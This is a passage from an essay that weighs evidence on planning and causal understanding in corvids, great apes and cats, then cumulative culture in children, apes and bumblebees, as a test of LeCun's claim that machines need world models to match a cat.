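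The best evidence against plain trial-and-error learning comes from earlier experiments that Jelbert and colleagues describe. Crows that had learned to choose large objects and water-filled tubes failed when the same things only marked where food was hidden. Jays did not learn to prefer a tube of one colour when colour was the only difference between the right tube and the wrong one. These birds seem to learn more readily when a cue makes physical sense. That falls short of understanding displacement, but a general-purpose habit learner would not show this difference.

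### Problems with hidden parts

In *Cognitive Processes Associated with Sequential Tool Use in New Caledonian Crows*, Wimpenny, Weir and colleagues (2009) reported that crows used up to three tools in sequence. But a bird that can see every part of such a problem may solve it moment by moment, without a plan. In *New Caledonian Crows Use Mental Representations to Solve Metatool Problems*, Gruber, Schiestl and colleagues (2019) therefore put the parts in separate compartments, so that a crow could see only one at a time.

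In the basic problem, the crow started with a short stick. One compartment held a tube with a stone inside, another held a tube with a longer stick inside, and a third held a box that released meat when a stone fell on its platform. The crow had to use its stick to get the stone, ignore the longer stick, and carry the stone to the box. In the second year of the study, the experimenters marked a trial as wrong if a crow picked up the tool and then only inspected a compartment, so the crow had to decide before looking.

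Of the 11 crows that started with this problem, four reached the standard of 16 correct trials in 20 with few errors, and four more reached it within 43 trials. The reverse problem, in which the crow used a stone to get a stick, was harder. Only four of those 11 crows solved it, and none of the three that started with it did so within 40 trials.

A second experiment mixed both problems with a shortcut. A crow that started with a stone sometimes had to use it to get a stick and sometimes had to take it straight to the food, depending on what was in the final compartment. Four of the eight crows succeeded, after 25 to 69 trials.

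Gruber and colleagues call their results conclusive evidence that birds can plan several steps ahead with tools, and the review *Macphail’s Null Hypothesis of Vertebrate Intelligence* agrees. The crows couldn't see what was where, so they must have remembered it. It is less clear whether they worked out the steps in advance. They averaged about 31 errors in one stage of training alone, and over dozens of trials a bird might learn a separate response to each arrangement.

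In a third experiment with a new variant of the task, three crows got 16, 17 and 18 of their first 20 trials right on the version that began with a stick, too quickly for much learning to have occurred. But the right choice in this version was to take the stick to a tube instead of a platform, so a crow that remembered where the tube was could have succeeded through a habit of taking sticks to tubes.

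### Ravens that save tools

Ravens don't habitually use tools, and nobody has seen them barter in the wild. In *Ravens parallel great apes in flexible planning for tool-use and bartering*, Kabadayi and Osvath (2017) taught captive ravens to do both. The ravens learned to open a box of food with a stone of the right size and to trade a bottle cap to a person for food. They also learned that some other objects were useless.

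The ravens then saw the box when they had no stone, or the person when they had no token. An hour later, in a different place, they could choose from a tray containing the useful object and three useless ones. The box or the person returned 15 minutes later, or 17 hours later in another experiment. In two further experiments the tray also held a piece of food, less attractive than the food the stone or token could get them. Five ravens took part, and the totals below are for three or four birds in each condition.

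| Experiment | Chose the stone | Chose the token |
|---|---|---|
| 15-minute wait | 50 of 56 | 143 of 144 |
| 17-hour wait | 17 of 18 | 24 of 24 |
| 15-minute wait, food on the tray | 31 of 42 | 41 of 56 |
| No wait, food on the tray | 42 of 42 | 56 of 56 |

Kabadayi and Osvath give two reasons for thinking this was planning. The ravens chose correctly on all eight of their first trials, before they could have learned from the consequences of saving an object. They also chose the stone or token more often when they could use it at once than when they had to wait. If they had come to value the object in itself, the wait should have made no difference.

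Jonathan Redshaw, Alex Taylor and Suddendorf published a critique the same year. The main concern, as Boeckle, Schiestl and colleagues (2020) describe it in *New Caledonian crows plan for specific future tool use*, was that training had made the useful object more attractive than the others, so an animal could pick it without thinking about the future. The same object was always right within each condition, so a raven never had to work out which future it was preparing for. Young children can pass spoon tests for a similar reason. When children under five had to choose between two valued objects, only one of which solved a problem they had just seen, they chose at chance, although they remembered the problem.

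In their reply, *Contrary to the Gospel, Ravens Do Plan Flexibly*, Osvath and Kabadayi (2018) defined flexible planning as making decisions about a future that the animal can't currently perceive, in an area where it has no natural predisposition. This definition turned out to be easy to satisfy.

### A learner without a world model

Lind, of Stockholm University, simulated the raven experiments using associative learning. His simulated raven stores two kinds of number. The first, v(S→B), is the learned value of taking action B in situation S. The second, w(S), is the learned value of the situation itself. When action B leads from situation S to a new situation S′, both numbers change:

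Δv(S→B) = α[u(S′) + w(S′) − v(S→B)]

Δw(S) = α[u(S′) + w(S′) − w(S)]

Here u is a value fixed at birth, such as that of food, and α is the learning rate. Each number moves a fraction α of the way towards the total value of what came next. The probability of choosing action B is

Pr(S→B) = exp(βv(S→B)) / Σ exp(βv(S→B′))

where the sum covers every available action B′, and β sets how strongly the animal favours the action with the highest value.

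The second update rule lets value spread backwards from food to whatever regularly comes before it. Animal trainers use the same effect when they reward a rabbit with a click, which the rabbit has often heard just before eating.

In Lind's simulations α is 0.2, the good food is worth 6 and each v starts at 1. A simplified example omits the small penalty Lind assigns to acting, starts each w at 0 and has the raven complete the whole sequence every time. On the first rehearsal, taking the stone leads only to the box, which is worth nothing yet, so the value of taking the stone falls to 1 + 0.2 × (0 − 1) = 0.8. Using the stone then produces food, and the learned value of the box rises to 0.2 × 6 = 1.2. On the second rehearsal, taking the stone leads to a box worth 1.2, so its value rises to 0.8 + 0.2 × (1.2 − 0.8) = 0.88.

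| Rehearsals | Learned value of the box (w) | Value of taking the stone (v) | Value of taking the stone if w stays at 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 1.20 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| 2 | 2.16 | 0.88 | 0.64 |
| 3 | 2.93 | 1.14 | 0.51 |
| 8 | 4.99 | 3.15 | 0.17 |
| 35 | 6.00 | 5.98 | 0.00 |

According to Lind, the ravens had at least eight rehearsals with the stone and 35 with the token. He assumes they tried each useless object five times without reward, which lowers its value to 0.33. With β at 1, the simulated raven would choose the stone first from the tray with probability e^3.15 / (e^3.15 + 3e^0.33), or about 85%. For the token, the probability would be about 99%. Eight correct first choices, four with each object, would happen about half the time, so the ravens' perfect first trials are weak evidence of planning.

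With the same numbers, the simulated raven shows what looks like self-control. Taking the food on the tray can never be worth more than 2, the value of the food itself, and by the sixth rehearsal taking the stone is worth more than taking the food. Without w, taking the stone loses value with each rehearsal, and the simulated raven chooses the food.

Lind's full simulations, run with 500 simulated animals, reproduced the high scores in the first raven experiment, the dip when food was on the tray, and the near-perfect scores when there was no wait. According to Lind, the ravens did better without a wait because every correct choice led straight to a reward, whereas with a wait they got a reward only every second time they chose the object. Simulations of a similar experiment with apes gave lower scores, as in the real results, because the apes had less training.

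Real ravens did better with the stone than simulated ones, and their dip with the token was larger. Nobody measured how much the ravens valued each object at the start, so the exact numbers matter little. Lind concludes only that one can't rule out associative learning, which seems right. He also notes that his model satisfies Osvath and Kabadayi's definition of flexible planning, even though it can't imagine a future.

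### Choosing a tool for a particular problem

A better test would vary the correct tool from trial to trial. Boeckle and colleagues preregistered such a test and ran it with New Caledonian crows. The team included Taylor and Suddendorf as well as researchers more inclined to credit birds with planning.

The crows learned to use a stick with a tube, a stone with a platform box, and a hook with a food dispenser. They also learned a routine using only the tube. A crow saw the tube with food in it for one minute, waited five minutes in the next compartment, chose one of five objects, and got access to the tube ten minutes later. In the test, the experimenters used the platform box and the dispenser on alternate trials instead of the tube. The right tool therefore changed from one trial to the next, and it was never the stick, which the crows had used to get the most food during the routine.

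Only four of the nine crows that started training reached the test. In ten trials each, they chose the correct object nine, seven, seven and three times. Choosing at random would give two on average. The first three scores are statistically significant, and the birds showed no sign of improving during the test.

A learner that took the object with the highest stored value would have kept choosing the stick. Boeckle and colleagues accept that they can't completely rule out some other form of association. For example, seeing the platform box might bring the stone to mind, and the crow might still be inclined towards the stone five minutes later. They suggest removing or destroying the apparatus while the crow watches. A crow that is planning should then take the piece of apple on the tray instead of the tool.

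This is the best evidence from corvids that I would expect a sceptic to take seriously, although it rests on three birds.

The crows also wanted the meat all along, so they prepared for a future situation rather than a future need. Of the experiments described here, only the one with scrub-jays meets the stricter criterion of preparing for a future need.

Simple learning can therefore explain the ravens' success, though it leaves some other corvid behaviour unexplained. LeCun's planner depends on f, the function that predicts where each action leads. Lind's simulated raven has no such function. It is model-free, meaning that it learns what actions are worth without predicting their results, yet it turns down food to save a stone for a box that isn't there. If real ravens work the same way, their success is no evidence that a machine needs a world model to act for the future. The same is true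 of LeCun's cat, unless it can also reach shelves by routes it has never practised.

Lind cites game-playing programs to show how much associative learning can achieve. Programs that learned video games from the screen and the score alone are better examples than those that mastered Go and chess, which also searched ahead through possible moves, using the rules of the game as a world model. But a model-free learner needs practice with each sequence of actions, and when the apparatus changes, as it did for Boeckle's crows, its stored values can favour the wrong tool.

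## Planning and causal reasoning in great apes and cats

The best evidence of planning and causal understanding in mammals comes from great apes: chimpanzees, bonobos, gorillas and orangutans. LeCun often talks about house cats, but research on them is sparse, and they have done badly in much of it.

### Apes that save tools

In *Apes save tools for future use* (2006), Nicholas Mulcahy and Josep Call gave apes a version of the spoon test, a decade before the raven experiments. Five bonobos and five orangutans first learned to use a tool to get food out of an apparatus. The experimenters then blocked the apparatus and offered each ape a selection of tools, only a quarter of which would work. The ape went to a waiting room, and the experimenters removed any tools it had left behind. An hour later it could return to the apparatus. To get the food, it had to choose a tool that worked, take it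 to the waiting room and bring it back.

The apes took the right tool and brought it back about 30% of the time, according to Live Science's *In the Tool Shed, Apes Plan Ahead*. An ape that always took a tool at random and always brought it back would succeed almost as often, 25% of the time, but an ape that gave no thought to the future would have no reason to carry a tool around for an hour. Mulcahy and Call report that the apes did better than their baseline. Individual apes also differed widely. An orangutan named Dokana brought the right tool nearly every time. When the wait was 14 hours, she brought it seven times and a bonobo named Kuno eight times, in 11 or 12 trials (accounts differ), where random choice would give about three.

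In a further experiment, apes could get food by bringing the tool back, without having to use it. Two of the four never brought it and the other two seldom did, according to Science News' *Mental Leap*. If apes carry tools only because they have been rewarded for it, they should have learned to do so here too. However, the two that never brought the tool never got the reward, so they had nothing to learn from. Mulcahy thinks the apes in the main experiments had to fail before they could plan, like the girl who dreamed of a pudding she couldn't eat, but an associative learner also improves after failing.

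Mathias and Helena Osvath made the choice harder in 2008 by adding a temptation. They taught two chimpanzees and an orangutan to get fruit soup with a hose, then offered them the hose alongside their favourite fruit when the soup was still about an hour away, as Live Science's *Like Humans, Other Apes Plan Ahead* describes. The Osvaths concluded from this and three related experiments that apes can override an immediate desire to meet a future need, and that they do it by experiencing the future event in their minds. The second conclusion is harder to accept than the first, because Lind's simulated raven also gives up food for a tool and can't imagine anything. The Osvaths argue that association doesn't explain all their results, but they had only three animals.

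Apes plan better in some settings than in others. In *Chimpanzees fail to plan in an exchange task* (2008), three chimpanzees saved a tool for later, but none saved an object to trade with a person, a task the ravens did almost perfectly. The chimpanzees may plan only when the result depends on their own actions.

The evidence hardest to attribute to training comes from apes that nobody had trained to prepare. *An Orangutan Hangs Up a Tool for Future Use* (Mulcahy, 2018) describes an orangutan that spontaneously hung up the tool he was using to rake in food, mostly when he could expect to need it again soon. This was one animal, and the tool's unusual size or weight may have prompted the behavior. *Bonobos innovate, plan, and transmit tool use* reports that some bonobos in a more natural group arrived at a food device already carrying tools or materials for making them.

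There is also some evidence that great apes can plan over several steps. In *The cognitive underpinnings of flexible tool use in great apes*, apes that used their fingers to move food through a maze with traps partly planned their moves several steps ahead. Apes that had to use a stick didn't learn to avoid the traps, perhaps because keeping track of both the stick and the food was too much for them. In *Sequential Tool Use in Great Apes* (Martin-Ordas, Schumacher and Call, 2012), apes used up to three tools in sequence, as New Caledonian crows had. Like the crows, though, they strongly preferred the longest tool however far away the food was, which suggests that they followed a rule of thumb more than they calculated which tool they needed.

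A plan may also have to allow for more than one outcome. In one test, an experimenter drops food into a tube shaped like an upside-down Y, and the animal can be sure of catching it only by covering both exits. *Can chimpanzees conceive of mutually exclusive future possibilities?* reports that five of 14 apes and monkeys covered both exits at some point without training, but all five went back to covering one. Other researchers reply that holding out two hands doesn't come naturally to chimpanzees. That reply is less convincing because these five had already made the movement before they went back to covering one exit.

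### The trap tube and Povinelli's critique

A planner needs to predict what its actions will do, so researchers have also tested what apes understand about objects. The best-known test uses a clear tube with a pit in the middle of its floor and a piece of food beside the pit. The animal must use a stick to push the food away from the pit and out of the tube.

Only a minority of capuchin monkeys and chimpanzees solved the problem, even after dozens of trials. The experimenters then turned the tube upside down, so that the pit was on top and harmless. The successful animals kept avoiding it, as though they had learned to push the food away from the pit without knowing what a pit does.

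In *Folk Physics for Apes* (2000), the American psychologist Daniel Povinelli argued from results like these that chimpanzees track things they can see, such as shapes and positions, and learn which ones go with food, but don't reason about hidden causes such as weight or force. *Causal Knowledge in Corvids, Primates, and Children* (Seed, Hanus and Call, 2011) disputes this but describes several of his experiments. In one, chimpanzees chose between two rakes with food in front of them. One rake would drag its food into a trap, and the other would drag it over a painted patch of the same size. All but one of the chimpanzees failed, and that one failed the follow-up tests. In another, the chimpanzees saw that a tool was broken but did not avoid it once its two pieces lay end to end.

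*Do Capuchin Monkeys (Cebus apella) Diagnose Causal Relations* recounts an experiment that supports the same conclusion. Chimpanzees had learned to stand blocks upright for food, and the experimenters sometimes gave them a block that couldn't stand. When it looked the same as the others, children inspected it to find out what was wrong, but the chimpanzees didn't.

Povinelli's critics first objected that the tasks were needlessly awkward. When experimenters gave chimpanzees one rake and let them decide where to put it, 80% raked from the correct side on the first trial, before they could learn from the result. In a wider tube, nine of ten apes preferred to pull the food towards them rather than push it. Three of the ten learned to avoid the pit and stopped avoiding it when the tube was upside down, but all three then failed the original pushing version. When eight chimpanzees could move the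 food with their fingers, all eight learned to avoid the trap, in an average of 66 trials.

The upside-down tube is also a weak control, because an animal loses nothing by avoiding a harmless pit. Seed and her colleagues therefore designed a two-hole tube in which the same familiar sight could require opposite actions. A black disc either sealed the bottom of a hole, which trapped the food, or covered the top, which let the food slide across.

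| Version | The two holes | Other change | Where the food should go |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | One sealed at the bottom, one covered at the top | None | Across the covered hole |
| B | One sealed at the bottom, one open | None | Down through the open hole |
| C | One covered at the top, one open | The ends of the tube are blocked | Down through the open hole |
| D | One covered at the top, one open | The tube rests on a shelf, so food can't be reached from below | Across the covered hole |

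An animal can solve A and B by avoiding any hole with a disc at the bottom. That rule is useless in C and D, where neither hole has a disc at the bottom. C and D have the same two holes, but the animal has to move the food away from the covered hole in C and towards it in D.

Seven of eight rooks learned tasks A and B, and one of the seven then solved both C and D. In a similar experiment with a box, one of eight chimpanzees solved both. These success rates are low, but one animal that understands barriers and gaps is enough for the independence claim, and a guesser would be unlikely to pass both tests. All but one of the chimpanzees with no experience of the box failed to solve a new version with a different size, shape, colour and material in 150 trials. Experienced chimpanzees solved it quickly, so they must have carried over something other than the look of the box.

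### Cues that make no causal sense

An animal might still achieve this result by learning a visual rule that happens to match the physics, especially if it has evolved a tendency to notice gaps and edges. To test for this, researchers give animals two versions of a problem. A cue predicts food equally well in both, but in only one is it related to why the food is there.

The comparison is useful because Lind's model and causal understanding lead to different predictions. In Lind's update rule, a value changes according to what follows an action, but the rule doesn't represent why it follows. If the animal notices both cues equally well and the rewards are the same, the values should grow equally fast in both versions, while an animal that understands the cause should find one version much easier. The table gives four such comparisons from Seed and colleagues.

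| Task | Version that makes causal sense | Version that doesn't | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two strings with food attached, one broken | The ape can see the break | A lid hides the strings, and an intact and a broken string on top of the lid show which is which | 8 of 12 apes solved the first, none the second |
| Two cups on a balance beam | Hidden food makes one cup sink | The experimenter pushes down the cup with the food | Chimpanzees chose the right cup only in the first |
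| Five closed bottles, one with juice | The juice bottle is heavier | The juice bottle is a different colour | Chimpanzees quickly learned the first, not the second |
| Two cups dragged over holes, one with food under it | One hole is open, so food under that cup would have fallen | Both holes are covered during the dragging, and one is opened afterwards | Apes chose the right cup only in the first |

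In the last task, the apes did better than chance from the first trial. They also saw the same scene in both versions when they chose, so they weren't simply avoiding cups that stood next to a hole.

The comparison assumes that chimpanzees find weight and colour equally noticeable. They do not seem to pay more attention to weight in general, because when both cues were arbitrary signals in another experiment, apes learned weight no more easily than colour, and some of the data suggested that they learned colour faster. Weight seems to help when it gives them a reason to expect food, as it does when a bottle is heavy.

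Apes use weight in other tasks too. In *Great apes use weight as a cue to find hidden food*, successful apes lifted one cup after another to compare them, without being taught to. In *Do Chimpanzees Use Weight to Select Hammer Tools?*, Schrauf, Call and colleagues (2012) gave chimpanzees three hammers that differed only in weight, and found that they used weight to choose one that would crack nuts. Povinelli could fairly reply that an ape feels an object's weight in its arm, so weight isn't hidden in these cases. The balance beam answers him better, because the chimpanzees had to work out which cup was heavier from its effect on the beam. Even there, the experimenter's hand was an extra visible difference between the two versions and could have distracted the chimpanzees.

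Call and his co-authors are not neutral judges, since they ran many of these experiments, and the one with the covered strings was still unpublished when they described it. Apes also don't always show the expected difference. In one experiment in *Inferring Unseen Causes*, chimpanzees had to work out where a ball had landed from the sound it made. They did no better than chance, whether or not the sound made causal sense.

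Still, the evidence as a whole is against Povinelli's strong claim. Some apes use facts about solidity, support and weight in ways that past rewards don't easily explain. But he was right that apes often fail when a fault is invisible, and that a clever-looking solution can come from a simple rule.

### What cats understand about objects

In the 1890s, the psychologist Edward Thorndike ran some of the most famous experiments on associative learning, shutting cats in puzzle boxes and watching them learn to escape to reach food. He argued that animals could learn by association, without any concept of causation. *Effects of Socialization on Problem Solving in Domestic Cats* notes that cats have since fallen out of favour for such research.

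The clearest negative result comes from 2009, when researchers tied treats to strings and put the treats out of reach of 15 cats. When there was only one string, every cat could pull it to get the treat. When two strings were side by side and only one had a treat, no cat consistently chose the right one. When the strings crossed, one cat consistently chose the wrong one, as it would if it pulled the end nearest the treat, and the rest did no better than chance.

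The cats may not have been trying to solve the problem. Scientific American's *What's going on in your cat's head* points out that they may just love pulling string, whether or not it leads to food. This objection is sensible, but it only removes a piece of evidence against causal reasoning in cats, without showing that they are capable of it.

Saho Takagi and colleagues used a task better suited to cats, which listen for their prey. In *There's no ball without noise* (2016), they tested whether cats that hear a rattle in a box expect something to fall out. A biologist's blog post, *Do cats understand the laws of physics?* (Why Evolution Is True, 2016), describes the method. Thirty cats in Japanese cat cafés watched an experimenter shake a box of metal balls and then turn it over. An electromagnet could hold the balls still during the shaking, so that the box made no noise, and could stop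 them from falling out when it was turned over. This allowed four combinations, with the box either rattling or silent and the balls either falling out or not. The cats then had 15 seconds to inspect the box.

When balls fell out, the cats looked at the box for longer if it had been silent. When nothing fell out, they looked for longer if it had rattled. Both results make sense if a rattle leads cats to expect an object. But after a rattle, they looked for about as long whether the balls fell out or not, although only the absence of balls should have surprised them. Takagi and her colleagues suggest that cats have a rudimentary understanding of gravity. The blog's more modest reading, that cats associate a sound with an object they can't yet see, is preferable. A cat that has heard a rattle and seen nothing come out has good reason to keep looking, whether or not it understands gravity.

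A later experiment by Takagi's group, *Socio-spatial cognition in cats*, used loudspeakers to make an owner's voice seem to jump between places. The cats reacted with surprise, but not when the sounds were unrelated to people or cats. They seem to keep track of where their owner is even when the owner is out of sight. This is a useful kind of world model, though it doesn't cover how objects affect each other.

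Cats know that hidden objects continue to exist. According to *Feline Cognition and the Role of Nutrition*, they easily find something they have seen disappear into a container. They usually fail when an experimenter moves the container behind a screen, secretly removes the object there and then shows them the empty container. To pass, a cat must infer that the object is behind the screen. Cats have passed versions that are more like hunting, but critics say the cats could have done so by association.

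The newest of these studies shows how hard cats are to test. Forman, Rowe and Leavens (2025), in *Object permanence in domestic cats (Felis catus) using violation-of-expectancy*, visited 18 cats at home and hid a toy in one of two boxes while each cat watched. The cats found it in only 16 of 36 trials, but in 15 of the others they didn't try. In the 21 trials where they did try, they looked in the right box first 15 times, so lack of interest explains much of the apparent failure.

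The experimenters then hid the toy again, held up a folder in front of the boxes, and either swapped them or only pretended to. When they took the folder away, the toy came out of either the box where the cat had last seen it or the other one, which should have been impossible. The logic of the infant experiments implies that the cats should have paid more attention to the impossible event, but they paid less. They approached or touched the box that the toy had come from in 24 of 36 ordinary trials, but in only 11 of 36 impossible ones. The cats evidently noticed some difference, but Forman and her colleagues call the response puzzling and don't know whether motivation or understanding explains it. Cats may avoid odd things. If so, researchers would have to decide in advance whether surprise makes a cat look more or less, because otherwise either result could count as success.

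One failure in the pilot study is more relevant to LeCun's example. The experimenters put a transparent barrier between three cats and the boxes. The cats could have walked around it, but they walked straight up to it, sat down and stopped trying to reach the boxes. Cats often fail such tests. A cat that uses a chair to reach a high shelf also takes a detour, but probably in a room it knows well.

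### Skilled movement and causal understanding

Cats still have remarkable perception and control. A cat judges a leap before it takes off, stalks a bird without startling it and recovers from a slip in a fraction of a second. Robots have had great difficulty with these feats, which also require some sort of prediction, because a cat in midair can do little to change where it will land.

Cats also seem to take their own size into account. Péter Pongrácz, a biologist in Budapest, tested 38 cats on openings of different heights and widths, and 30 finished the experiment. According to Science News Explores' *Analyze This*, most hesitated before the shortest opening, but only eight paused before the narrowest. Pongrácz suggests that cats picture their own size as they plan how to approach a gap. They might equally have learned from experience which gaps are uncomfortable.

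A commenter on Why Evolution Is True proposed telling skill from understanding by comparing how a trained cat and a robot that calculates its jumps would perform on the Moon. The robot would measure the lower gravity and land correctly the first time, while the cat would jump too far and need to practise. That is probably right, but it doesn't show that the cat has no world model, because a model learned entirely from jumps on Earth would make the same mistake. The cat may well have a very good model of its own body in familiar conditions and a poor one of strings, barriers and boxes.

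LeCun's claim that no machine is as clever as a cat conflates these two abilities. His audience probably thinks of the leap, which is good evidence about movement. The experiments give little reason to think that cats plan with a general understanding of cause and effect, but there have been too few experiments, and the cats were too uncooperative, to rule this out.

The first premise of his argument would be much stronger if he had said "ape" or "crow". Several apes and at least a few corvids have solved physical problems in ways that learned visual rules don't easily explain, so physical understanding can exist without language. Planning probably can too, but the evidence is thinner because it comes from a handful of animals, most of which planned only a few steps ahead for food they already wanted. The comparison with machines would also be less clear, because a cat clearly moves better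 than most robots, but it is not obvious whether a chimpanzee understands a balance beam better than a computer program does.

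## What language and accumulated culture add

If some apes understand weight, support and solidity, that understanding alone can't explain why only humans build bridges. Individual humans may be much better thinkers than apes. Alternatively, humans may differ mainly in how well they learn from one another and preserve what they learn, so that each generation starts with what earlier ones worked out. If the second explanation is right, LeCun's argument leaves out much of what makes human intelligence unusual, because it is mostly about what a single mind learns by watching and acting.

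### The ratchet and the collective brain

The psychologist Michael Tomasello compares human culture to a ratchet, a wheel that turns in only one direction. As *The SocialAI school* explains the idea, inventions spread so fast that people rarely lose them, and later generations improve them. The result is cumulative culture, knowledge and techniques that improve over generations beyond what one person could invent.

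The bow and arrow is probably too complex for one person to invent from scratch, according to Reindl, Gwilliams and colleagues (2020), in *Skills and motivations underlying children’s cumulative cultural learning*. The inventor needs a piece of wood that bends without snapping, a cord that can take the strain, and a shaft straight enough to fly. None of these brings down an animal by itself, so someone who has made only a good bowstring gets no food from it and no sign of being on the right track. People who already make cord for tying things and straight shafts for spears have much less left to invent. Nobody has tested whether a person working alone for a lifetime could do it, so the claim remains only probable.

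In *Young children copy cumulative technological design in the absence of action information*, Reindl, Apperly and colleagues (2017) showed four- to six-year-olds a tower design that children that age don't come up with alone. The children then built taller towers than children who hadn't seen it, even when they had seen only the finished tower and not how to make it.

The anthropologist Joseph Henrich and his colleague Michael Muthukrishna go further and credit inventions to whole populations, which they call collective brains. According to *Small steps for mankind*, they see an inventor as the place where previously separate ideas meet. *Paradox of diversity in the collective brain* argues that how fast a population innovates depends on how much its members interact, how accurately they pass things on, and how varied their ideas and practices are. It also argues that people only partly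 understand how most things around them work, and don't realise this, but solutions can still accumulate because people copy whatever seems to work. Partial understanding helps with small improvements, but large leaps usually come from luck or from combining existing ideas.

A village may own a bow that no member could have designed or can fully explain. This does not fit easily with the view that intelligence consists mainly of planning with a good world model.

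Some of the best measurements of cumulative culture come from programming contests. Miu, Gulley and colleagues (2018), in *Innovation and cumulative culture through tweaks and leaps in online programming contests*, studied 14 years of contests in which entrants could copy one another's programs. Small changes to the current best entry accounted for 16 times as many improvements as big departures from it. Each entry drew on only a few others, but later entries combined ideas from many people through repeated copying. The entries also grew more alike, which is a drawback if innovation depends partly on variety.

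### Testing children against apes

Tomasello, Call and others use the term "cultural intelligence hypothesis" for the idea that humans are specialised for learning from others. It predicts an age at which children are still like apes with objects but already far ahead with people. If humans were instead just cleverer all round, small children should beat apes at everything. *Humans Have Evolved Specialized Skills of Social Cognition* (Herrmann, Call and colleagues, 2007) tested the hypothesis by giving 16 kinds of task to 105 German children aged two and a half, 106 chimpanzees and 32 orangutans. The children had been talking for about a year but were still several years from starting school.

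On the physical tasks, children and chimpanzees were right about 68% of the time and orangutans 59%. On the social tasks, children were right 74% of the time, chimpanzees 36% and orangutans 33%.

| Task | Children | Chimpanzees | Orangutans |
|---|---|---|---|
| Track a reward that moves while hidden | 79% | 64% | 60% |
| Track a reward after locations change | 57% | 70% | 47% |
| Judge quantities after more is added | 64% | 69% | 61% |
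| Use noise to find a reward | 85% | 61% | 56% |
| Tell which tools will work | 71% | 61% | 63% |
| Use a stick to get a reward out of reach | 23% | 74% | 38% |
| Solve a problem after watching a demonstration | 86% | 10% | 7% |
| Gesture to get a hidden reward | 72% | 74% | 73% |
| Work out what someone was trying to do | 85% | 59% | 56% |

Children beat chimpanzees on three of the four causal tasks. The two groups came out level on causality overall only because of the stick task, which each child and chimpanzee tried once. Without that trial, the children would lead by about 80% to 63%. About two-thirds of the gap in the social scores comes from the three trials in which someone demonstrated a solution. So the finding that children match chimpanzees on physical tasks but beat them on social ones depends quite heavily on four trials out of roughly a hundred.

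Herrmann and colleagues acknowledge that the children did better on causality. They allow that humans may be special in having a general ability to understand hidden causes, including the thoughts behind other people's behaviour, which is close to Povinelli's view. They also mention that dogs do better than chimpanzees on social tasks and worse on physical ones. Dogs have no cumulative culture, so their social skill can't be enough to produce it.

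Other researchers, including Leavens, Bard and Hopkins (2017) in *The mismeasure of ape social cognition*, doubt that psychologists compare human and ape social skills fairly. Their main complaint, according to the University of Portsmouth's *Environment, more than evolution, might underlie human-ape differences in social cognition*, is that researchers compare apes from institutions with children from Western families, using Western gestures such as pointing. The chimpanzees in the 2007 experiment lived in African sanctuaries, in close contact with human carers, and they gestured for a hidden reward as well as the children did. But they were much worse at understanding the experimenter's cues, as one would expect if they had had less practice with people. The sample of children was also narrow. According to *A cross-cultural investigation of young children's spontaneous invention of tool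 use behaviours*, research on children's tool use has mostly ignored children outside Westernised, industrialised societies.

The test battery may also be too coarse to detect some differences between species. Schmitt, Pankau and Fischer (2012), in *Old World Monkeys Compare to Apes in the Primate Cognition Test Battery*, gave it to 18 macaques and baboons, which scored much like apes. Either these monkeys are about as clever as apes, or the battery misses differences between them. In the second case, it could also miss differences between chimpanzees and children.

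### A puzzle box with three stages

A test of cumulative learning needs a problem with steps that build on one another. Dean, Kendal and colleagues (2012), in *Identification of the Social and Cognitive Processes Underlying Human Cumulative Culture*, used a box with a sliding door. Pushing the door released a piece of carrot. Pressing a button let the door slide further, to a piece of apple, and turning a dial let it slide further still, to grapes. Groups of three- and four-year-olds had the same box, with stickers that got bigger and more attractive at each stage.

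Of 35 children, 15 reached the third stage within two and a half hours. One of 33 chimpanzees did so in 30 hours, and four more reached the second stage. In 53 hours, only two capuchin monkeys reached the second stage, and none got further. Other groups of chimpanzees did little better when they could watch a chimpanzee trained to solve the whole box.

The children worked on the box together. They gave one another 23 clear instructions, such as "push that button there", all in words and about a third with a gesture too. They also gave away stickers 215 times, while the chimpanzees and capuchins never voluntarily gave away any food. Every child who reached the third stage had received instruction or gifts, or had mostly copied what others did. None of the 11 children without such support reached it. Dean and colleagues also tested other explanations, such as theft discouraging the solvers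 or dominant animals monopolizing the box, and found little support for them. They concluded that teaching, imitation and generosity were directly responsible for the children's success.

That conclusion was too strong, because nobody had checked whether a child could solve the box alone. Eight years later Reindl and colleagues, including Dean and Kendal, gave 35 children of about the same age up to 20 minutes each with the original box and no other children present. Nine reached the third stage, fewer than the 15 who did so in groups, but the difference is not statistically significant. Company seems to have helped mainly at the beginning, since 19 of the children working alone never solved even the first stage, compared with 8 of those in groups.

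The control also creates a problem for the cultural account that its designers don't discuss. Nine children out of 35, working alone for 20 minutes, did far better than chimpanzees that had company for 30 hours. Social learning during the experiment can't explain that. The children may have been better individual problem-solvers, as the rival hypothesis predicts, or they may have already come across plenty of buttons and dials at home, in which case culture had helped them before the experiment began.

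Chimpanzees are also reluctant to give up a method that works. In *Foundations of cumulative culture in apes*, experimenters taught chimpanzees a laborious way of getting a token out of a box, then let them watch another chimpanzee use a quicker one. Only a small minority switched until the experimenters made the old method much less efficient, after which most did. In *Cognitive flexibility supports the development of cumulative cultural learning in children*, Davis, Rawlings and colleagues (2022) gave a similar problem to 167 American children aged three to five. Most of the children who had first learned the inefficient method switched to the better one.

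### Culture in bees and chimpanzees

Many animals have culture in the modest sense of lasting habits that they learn from one another. Whether any have *cumulative* culture depends on the definition. Some researchers require only that a habit improve as individuals modify it and pass it on. Japanese macaques may qualify by that standard, because over several decades they went from rinsing sweet potatoes in a stream to washing them in the sea and digging their own pools. Other researchers also require that no individual could have invented the result alone, as seems true of the bow. The macaques probably fail that test, and so do the children with the puzzle box.

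The stricter test seemed to separate humans from all other animals until Bridges, Royka and colleagues (2024) tried it on insects in *Bumblebees socially learn behaviour too complex to innovate alone*. To reach a drop of sugar solution in a box, a bee had to push a blue tab out of the way and then a red one. The first push earned no reward. Three colonies had access to the boxes for 36 or 72 hours without a demonstrator, and no bee opened one. Even the bees being trained as demonstrators did not learn the first step until the experimenters put a temporary reward under the blue tab.

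The experimenters then paired 15 untrained bees with trained ones for up to about 13 hours. Five learned to open the box, although they had never received a reward for pushing the blue tab. All five had watched demonstrators that squeezed between the tabs in a single movement. None of the five bees whose demonstrators made two separate pushes learned to open it. Bridges and colleagues give a plausible explanation that doesn't require imitation. A bee following close behind a squeezing demonstrator makes the same movement, and the sugar comes soon enough afterwards that the bee can connect the two through associative learning.

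In March 2024, van Leeuwen, DeTroy and colleagues reported in *Chimpanzees use social information to acquire a skill they fail to innovate* that chimpanzees, too, had learned from others a skill they had failed to invent.

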